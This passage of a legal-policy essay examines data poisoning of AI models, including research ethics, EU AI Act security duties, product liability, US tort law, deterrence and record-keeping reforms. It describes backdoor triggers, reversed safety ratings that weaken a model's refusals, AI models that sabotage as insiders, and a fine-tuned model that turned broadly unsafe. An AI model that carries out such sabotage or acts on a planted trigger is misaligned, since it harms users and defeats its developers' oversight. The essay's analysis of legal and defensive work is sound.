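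The risk grows when researchers test whether other people would catch the poison. In 2020 two researchers at the University of Minnesota used invented identities to send patches to the volunteers who maintain Linux, the free software that runs most web servers. The patches seemed to fix small bugs but would have introduced security flaws. The researchers said they stepped in before anyone could add the bad code to Linux, and supplied correct patches instead.

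The experiment became a scandal in April 2021. A leading maintainer banned the university from contributing, and volunteers began rechecking hundreds of its earlier patches. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. A review by senior Linux developers found that the maintainers had caught or ignored all the deliberately flawed patches, so the main harm was the loss of volunteers' time. No prosecution or lawsuit seems to have followed, and a hacking charge would have been difficult because the flawed code never got into Linux.

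A researcher who tried the same thing with a poisoned dataset would have less control. Linux maintainers review a patch before accepting it, which gives the researcher a chance to withdraw it. Someone who uploads a dataset to an open hub may not get that chance, because a developer can download it within minutes. A patch is also much easier to remove than what a model has learned.

Since May 2022, US Justice Department policy has been that federal prosecutors "should decline prosecution" under the hacking statute if the evidence shows good-faith security research (quoted in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, 2023). The policy requires researchers to design their work to avoid harming people and to use the results mainly to improve security. It would probably protect someone who accidentally damaged a system during a careful test, but would be less useful to someone who left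 a working backdoor on a public hub for a month to see who downloaded it.

Even a careful researcher can't rely on the policy completely. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing, and the department can change it. It also defines good-faith research in terms of "accessing" a computer, which describes probing a server better than posting a file for others to download. *Van Buren* doesn't help much either, because poisoning researchers face more risk from the damage offence than from the access offences.

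The policy also doesn't cover fraud. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) became interested in this problem while planning a study of online age checks. They had found a way to avoid unauthorised access but would still have had to give the systems false information. Their paper, *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, lists data poisoning among the research methods that can involve deception.

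Wire fraud law might apply even to a researcher who wants to publish a paper rather than take anyone's money. Xiao and colleagues point out that confidential business information can count as property, as the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), in which a journalist had leaked a newspaper's forthcoming articles to investors. If a researcher posed as a data seller to learn how a developer's secret filter worked, a prosecutor could argue that the researcher had obtained property by deception.

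Cases about undercover investigations offer researchers some protection. In *Desnick v. ABC* (1995), a federal appeals court rejected a fraud claim against a broadcaster that had sent people with hidden cameras into an eye clinic, because it saw only a scheme to expose bad practices. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Wasden* (2018), another appeals court struck down Idaho's ban on lying to enter a farm or food plant, but upheld its ban on lying to get a job there in order to harm the business. By analogy, a researcher who took a paid labelling job under false pretences and reversed the ratings might be more exposed than one who only posted data under a false name.

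Xiao and colleagues advise researchers to ask permission where possible, use as little deception as they can, and avoid obtaining anything of value. A researcher who wants to test a hub's checks could ask the hub for a private copy of its scanning system and run the poisoned dataset through it. This would show whether the dataset would have passed, but not whether developers would download it and train on it, which may be what the researcher most wants to know.

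A researcher could measure a model's weakness to backdoors with a harmless trigger that only makes it print a nonsense word. Developers who discovered the trigger might still have to pay for an investigation. If 30 companies had trained on the poisoned dataset and each spent $6,000, the total would be $180,000, and each company would pass the $5,000 threshold for a civil claim. The researcher could argue that a nonsense word isn't damage and that the purpose was to measure a weakness, but would have to make that argument in court.

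Xiao and colleagues note that many universities would prefer not to become the test case. The risk also varies within a research team, since a fraud conviction could force a student on a visa to leave the country, a danger a tenured professor would not face. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that honest researchers were the people most likely to obey websites' terms of service, because a determined attacker wouldn't read them.

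## Who pays when a poisoned model causes harm, and what deters poisoners

Someone injured by a poisoned model will usually sue the company that made it, and a new EU directive will make such lawsuits easier. From December 9, 2026, it makes companies liable for injuries from defective software, even if a saboteur caused the defect. The EU's AI Act also requires some developers to protect their training data, although its main rule on this doesn't apply until December 2027.

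Both laws put pressure on developers but leave poisoners to be dealt with under older laws on hacking, fraud and contract. Some of those carry heavy penalties, but the penalties do little to deter poisoners who expect to get away with it.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act mentions data poisoning by name, but only as something developers must guard against. Article 15(5), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires the security of high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that try to manipulate the training data. It also covers tampering with pre-trained components, so a company that builds on someone else's model can't check only its own data.

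An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety part of one, that needs an outside assessment under those laws, as many medical devices do. Having millions of users doesn't by itself make a general chatbot high-risk.

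Article 15 requires measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, not the exclusion of every poisoned document. A company that screened its data carefully but missed a hidden trigger might therefore have complied. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in both this article and the one on the largest models. Article 15(5) is awkward to apply to sabotage by employees because it begins with attacks by "unauthorised third parties", which doesn't naturally describe an engineer with permission to edit the dataset. The later sentence on poisoning has no such limit, so a regulator could reasonably apply it to insiders too.

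Article 15 was due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027 for those systems and to August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems on the market before the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore release a hiring tool in November 2027, leave its design alone, and never have to meet Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities don't get this permanent exemption, but their providers have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

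### Security duties for the largest models

Article 55 separately requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and to keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The law firm Steptoe notes that the 2026 amendments didn't postpone them.

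The security duty in Article 55 doesn't mention training data. *Recital 115* of the Act suggests securing datasets as one way to protect a model, but a recital is an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the Act and creates no duty of its own. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) make the most specific commitment, which is to check training data "for indications of tampering". Signing is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the Act.

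That promise appears in a list of measures against insiders, including AI models that carry out sabotage, so it may not oblige a developer to look for poisoned web pages. The same list requires background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to an unreleased model's parameters. A freelance rater who only compares pairs of answers has no such access, so the list doesn't require a check, even though reversed ratings can weaken a model's refusals.

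The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Developers have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. The 15-day deadline would probably apply to the firework injury in the earlier example. The first report doesn't have to explain the cause, but the final one must include a root-cause analysis. Developers must keep their records for at least five years.

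Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for breaching Article 15 or Article 55 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Penningtons warns of fines of up to €35 million or 7%, but that maximum is for prohibited uses of AI. The injured person receives none of this money and has to bring a separate claim.

### When is a poisoned model defective?

The main European claim will come under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Claimants will sue under the national laws that implement it. The directive settles an old argument by treating software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. A chatbot released in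 November 2026 stays under the old law, but if the developer later substantially updates it, the directive treats it as a new product.

Suppose a hospital uses an infusion pump whose software uses an AI model to set doses. A saboteur has poisoned the model's training data, and the pump gives a patient too much of a drug, causing €300,000 in losses. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a pump that overdoses people is clearly defective. The patient doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, and a warning in the manual that "AI can make mistakes" wouldn't make the pump safe.

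The patient normally has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. That would be very hard without access to the manufacturer's records, so the directive lets the court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the patient presents a plausible case. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the pump was defective. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, was likely. The directive's recitals give machine learning as an example of such technology.

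A court also presumes a defect when a product breaches a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The patient could cite Article 15 of the AI Act once it applies to medical devices in August 2028, about 20 months after the directive takes effect. Until then, the patient would have to rely on the security requirements in medical-device law.

Liability is less clear when the model only gives advice, because the directive covers software but not information. This distinction already mattered under the old law. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot developer could argue that a false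 painkiller dose is the same kind of mistake. The user would reply that a newspaper only carries the words its staff put there, whereas the chatbot's software produced the dose by running as it had been trained to. The user has the better argument, but no court seems to have decided the point under the new directive.

The directive also doesn't cover many of the losses that poisoning is likely to cause. Only individuals can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and lost or corrupted private data. The shopkeeper whose poisoned invoicing program lost $30,000 would get nothing under it, and a developer couldn't recover the cost of retraining.

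### Why sabotage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's bill

Under Article 13 of the directive, a company's liability to the victim isn't reduced when someone else's act also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of an outsider who exploits a security weakness. Even if a court found the saboteur 90% to blame, the pump's manufacturer would still owe the patient all €300,000. It could then try to recover the money from the saboteur under national law, at its own risk and expense.

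This arrangement is harsh on a careful manufacturer, but otherwise the patient would have to look for the saboteur. The manufacturer chose the data and can test the model, insure itself and spread the cost over all its customers. It can't use a contract to limit what it owes the patient, but it can ask the court to reduce the award if the victim was careless. This would matter more in the case of the man who made the firework than in the patient's.

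The manufacturer's best defence is that nobody could have found the defect. It has to prove that the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time wasn't enough to discover it, so showing that its own engineers didn't know is not enough. Researchers have written about data poisoning for many years, and *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) traces one attack on spam filters back to 2008. But knowing that backdoors exist doesn't mean being able to find a particular one. If no known test would have revealed this trigger, the defence might succeed, except in countries that have chosen not to allow it.

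The manufacturer can also lose this defence over time, because the court considers what was discoverable during the whole period in which the manufacturer could still update the pump. If researchers published a reliable test in March and the patient was injured in September, the manufacturer would have to explain why it hadn't used the test.

The directive probably doesn't cover a person who posts a poisoned dataset for free, because it applies only to products supplied in the course of business. Someone who sells a dataset is more likely to be covered, since the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. The seller would argue that a dataset is information, not a product. Either way, the company that trained on the data remains liable for its own model.

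### The same injury in the United States

American law has no single rule like Article 13. A patient could sue the pump's manufacturer for negligence, product liability or both, and the result would vary from state to state.

In a negligence claim, the patient has to show that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care. Penningtons warns British companies that they risk such claims if their data checks are inadequate. In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues could find no industry standard for judging a developer's precautions, but claimants now have more guidance to cite. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) names data poisoning as a risk particular to AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the EU's Code may shape global expectations of the leading developers. Both codes are voluntary and neither binds an American jury, but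 a developer that never checked its data for tampering would have trouble dismissing them.

Under the *Restatement of Torts*, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. A typical example is a tin of soup with glass in it. Poisoned data resembles a contaminated ingredient, so a patient overdosed by a pump that relies on a poisoned model could argue that the pump departed from its intended design. The manufacturer would answer that every copy of the software is identical and works as built, so the patient must instead prove a design defect by showing that a reasonable alternative would have been safer.

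American courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a chatbot proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. European courts will have to draw a similar line between software and information.

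The manufacturer could then argue that the poisoner's crime broke the chain of causation. American courts traditionally treat an unforeseeable crime by a third party as a superseding cause, which relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a woman died after taking a Tylenol capsule that someone had laced with cyanide. A federal court in New York ruled for the manufacturer because the packaging, which had three tamper-resistant seals, was reasonably safe and no packaging could stop every determined criminal.

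But the Tylenol killer tampered with the bottle after it had left the factory. Data poisoning happens while the developer is still making the product, so it is more like slipping cyanide into the mixing vat. A developer would also struggle to call the crime unforeseeable when the claim is that it should have guarded against exactly that crime. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), hackers had stolen the personal data of about 62,000 current and former employees of a medical centre and used some of it to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the centre had a duty to take reasonable care of the data, and that the hackers' crime didn't remove that duty.

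Even if the patient wins, the poisoner's share of the blame may reduce what the manufacturer owes. Suppose the losses are $300,000 and the jury puts 70% of the fault on the poisoner and 30% on the manufacturer. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient collects $90,000 from the manufacturer and has to pursue the poisoner for the rest. Other states make the manufacturer pay everything, or don't let a jury compare carelessness with a deliberate crime. In Europe the manufacturer would owe the full amount.

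### A $100,000 penalty and a 1% chance

Suppose a poisoner faces a penalty of $100,000 and has a 1% chance of being identified. Even if identification always led to payment, the expected penalty would be only $1,000, so a marketer who expected to earn $2,000 from planted claims would go ahead. A legislature could remove the expected profit by doubling the penalty, or investigators could do so by doubling the chance of identification. Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of getting caught than to the size of the punishment. A larger fine also does little to deter someone who couldn't pay the smaller one, though the threat of prison may still deter them.

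An artist who posts cloaked pictures under her own name is certain to be identified. If there were only a 5% chance that a court would make her pay the $100,000, her expected cost would be $5,000, five times the anonymous saboteur's. Raising the penalty for all poisoning would mostly frighten honest people like her, along with researchers who publish their methods.

Some poisoners won't weigh the legal risk. Poison Fountain's organisers believe that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and a foreign intelligence officer may have a government's protection. A developer has to rely on keeping such people's poisoned data out of the training set.

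### Why poisoners are hard to catch

A developer often discovers poison long after it arrives. A crawler might collect a page in January, training might take until May, and a user might first trigger the backdoor in November. By then the website's host may have deleted the records showing who uploaded the page. American investigators can require an internet company to preserve records for 90 days and renew the request once, but that only helps if the records still exist. The crawler's copy usually shows a web address and a date, not the author's name. If other websites have copied the page, the developer may not know which version came first.

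Identifying a page's author doesn't prove that the page affected the model. Penningtons describes an experiment in which researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave unsafe answers to questions unrelated to programming. A developer that finds a similar fault in its own model could easily blame a saboteur when the cause was a badly chosen dataset.

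A defendant abroad is harder to prosecute or sue. Extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and poisoning may not be. Merely adding false data, for example, falls outside the EU offence of illegal data interference. Some countries won't extradite their own citizens for any offence. A developer that wins damages in an American court still has to persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment, which may cost more than the defendant owns.

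### Better records for safety training data

These problems are easier to fix for safety training data than for the open web, because there is much less of it and the developer usually chooses who supplies it. If a developer collects 200,000 ratings and keeps a kilobyte of records about each, the log takes up 200 megabytes, less than many phone apps.

The developer could start by having contributors sign their work digitally. Software uses each contributor's secret key to produce a signature for a particular file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that file and that nobody has changed the file since. The signature doesn't show that the contents are honest or who used the key. The developer or its intermediary would need to check contributors' identities when issuing keys, and someone could still steal a key.

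Logs connect the signature to the model. They should record who submitted each example, who edited it later and which training runs used it. Cinà and colleagues recommend such audit trails, along with limits on who may change training data and continuous system monitoring. They note that a developer can use the trail to exclude a malicious user or reduce their privileges. Losing an account the same day may deter an annotator more than a possible lawsuit three years later. Cinà and colleagues also suggest collecting data at different times and places, which makes it harder for a single poisoner to supply much of it.

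Explicit contract terms remove some of the arguments a poisoner could make in court. Contributors who have agreed not to insert hidden triggers or deliberately reverse ratings can hardly claim they had permission. The terms can also require disputes with foreign suppliers to go to arbitration, since a treaty requires courts in more than 170 countries to enforce most arbitration awards. An award is useful against a data company with assets, but not against an annotator earning $2 an hour. The contract should also include the supplier's promises about the quality of its data.

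Finally, the developer should keep the exact dataset and a copy of the model from before the suspicious data went in, so that it can retrain with and without that data to show what difference the data made. Engineers who rush to delete the bad examples and train over the faulty model may destroy evidence the developer needs to prove its case.

The table shows how these measures might change the arithmetic. The percentages are invented, and each assumes that the previous step succeeded.

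| Step | Anonymous web page | Signed and logged safety data |
|---|---|---|
| The developer notices the poison | 10% | 40% |
| Investigators trace it to a person | 10% | 75% |
| The court accepts the proof | 50% | 60% |
| The penalty can be enforced | 50% | 50% |
| Overall chance of paying | 0.25% | 9% |
| Expected cost of a $100,000 penalty | $250 | $9,000 |

For the web page, the first two steps give the 1% chance of identification used above. A legislature that raised only the penalty would have to set it at $3.6 million to bring the expected cost in this case to $9,000.

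Record-keeping has drawbacks. Logs of named workers' choices are personal data, which the developer has to protect and eventually delete. Some good contributors will refuse to give their names. A developer may also worry that its records will help an injured person sue it. But under the EU directive, a developer with nothing to disclose may still be liable, because a court can presume a defect when proof is too difficult.

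### Possible reforms

陈 and 朱 would give priority to record-keeping. Marketers would record what they published, where and when, and AI companies would record their sources and how they dealt with illegal content. Each party would keep records only of what it controls, and algorithms in high-risk uses might later be audited. AI companies would also be responsible for managing their training data, but not liable for every false page a chatbot cites. The proposal concerns marketing in China, but the same records would help in most poisoning cases.

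The EU's Code already provides for incident reporting, but it focuses on serious incidents, so a developer that finds a poisoned dataset before anyone gets hurt may not have to report it. Lawmakers could extend the duty to near misses. If 30 companies had downloaded the same dataset, one report could warn the other 29. But the report would also reveal information about the developer's filters that poisoners could use, so it would have to be confidential at first. Companies would probably also want a promise that regulators wouldn't use their reports as grounds for a fine.

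Legislators could address the gaps in existing law with a specific criminal offence, a safe harbour for artists and stricter liability for dataset hosts, though others may already have proposed versions of these. The offence could cover anyone who knowingly plants data to weaken a model's safeguards and thereby creates a serious risk of death or injury. Prosecutors wouldn't have to argue about whether a worse model is a "damaged" computer, or wait until someone has died. Britain's section 3ZA offence works similarly.

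A safeguard would be hard to define. A rule against explaining how to make nerve gas clearly qualifies, but a developer might also train its chatbot not to criticise the company, and the criminal law shouldn't protect that. The requirement of physical danger would exclude such cases, as well as ordinary cloaked pictures and jokes about soup. The offence would still need an exception for careful research. By itself it would do little to deter poisoners, because it would make them easier to convict but not easier to find.

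A safe harbour would protect artists who alter only their own work and attach a mark that software can read. Berman's failed bill offers a rough model, since it combined immunity for copyright owners with limits on the harm they could do. Developers could skip marked pictures, so only those that ignored the mark would run any risk. Many artists would be satisfied if developers skipped their work. But the mark would also help less scrupulous developers find pictures to clean with software like LightShed, so the law might also have to forbid removing the alterations. Courts would need to watch for people who try to claim the safe harbour for poisoned medical data by marking it as art.

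Stricter liability would make a dataset hub pay if it distributed poisoned data without checking it. A hub is much easier to find than an uploader. But if it scanned 500,000 datasets and wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have to review 5,000 harmless ones. At two hours each and $100 an hour, that would cost $1 million, which a large company could afford and a university archive probably couldn't. The scan might still miss a backdoor like the one Clarke and colleagues created, which appeared only after they mixed the dataset with clean data. It seems more sensible to require the hub only to keep records of who uploaded each dataset, remove a dataset promptly after a credible warning, and tell everyone who had downloaded it.

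Lawmakers could also require developers to carry insurance. The EU directive doesn't require this, but it does require the Commission to report on whether product-liability insurance is available. Insurance would pay victims when a small developer couldn't, and insurers could insist on signed data and good logs before offering cover.

Poisoning is hard to insure because many developers use the same data, so one poisoned dataset can lead to many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 0.5% chance per year of a $2 million claim. The expected cost is $10,000 per company, so a premium of $14,000 seems sufficient and brings in $14 million a year. But if one poisoned dataset caused claims against 200 of those companies, the insurer would owe $400 million.
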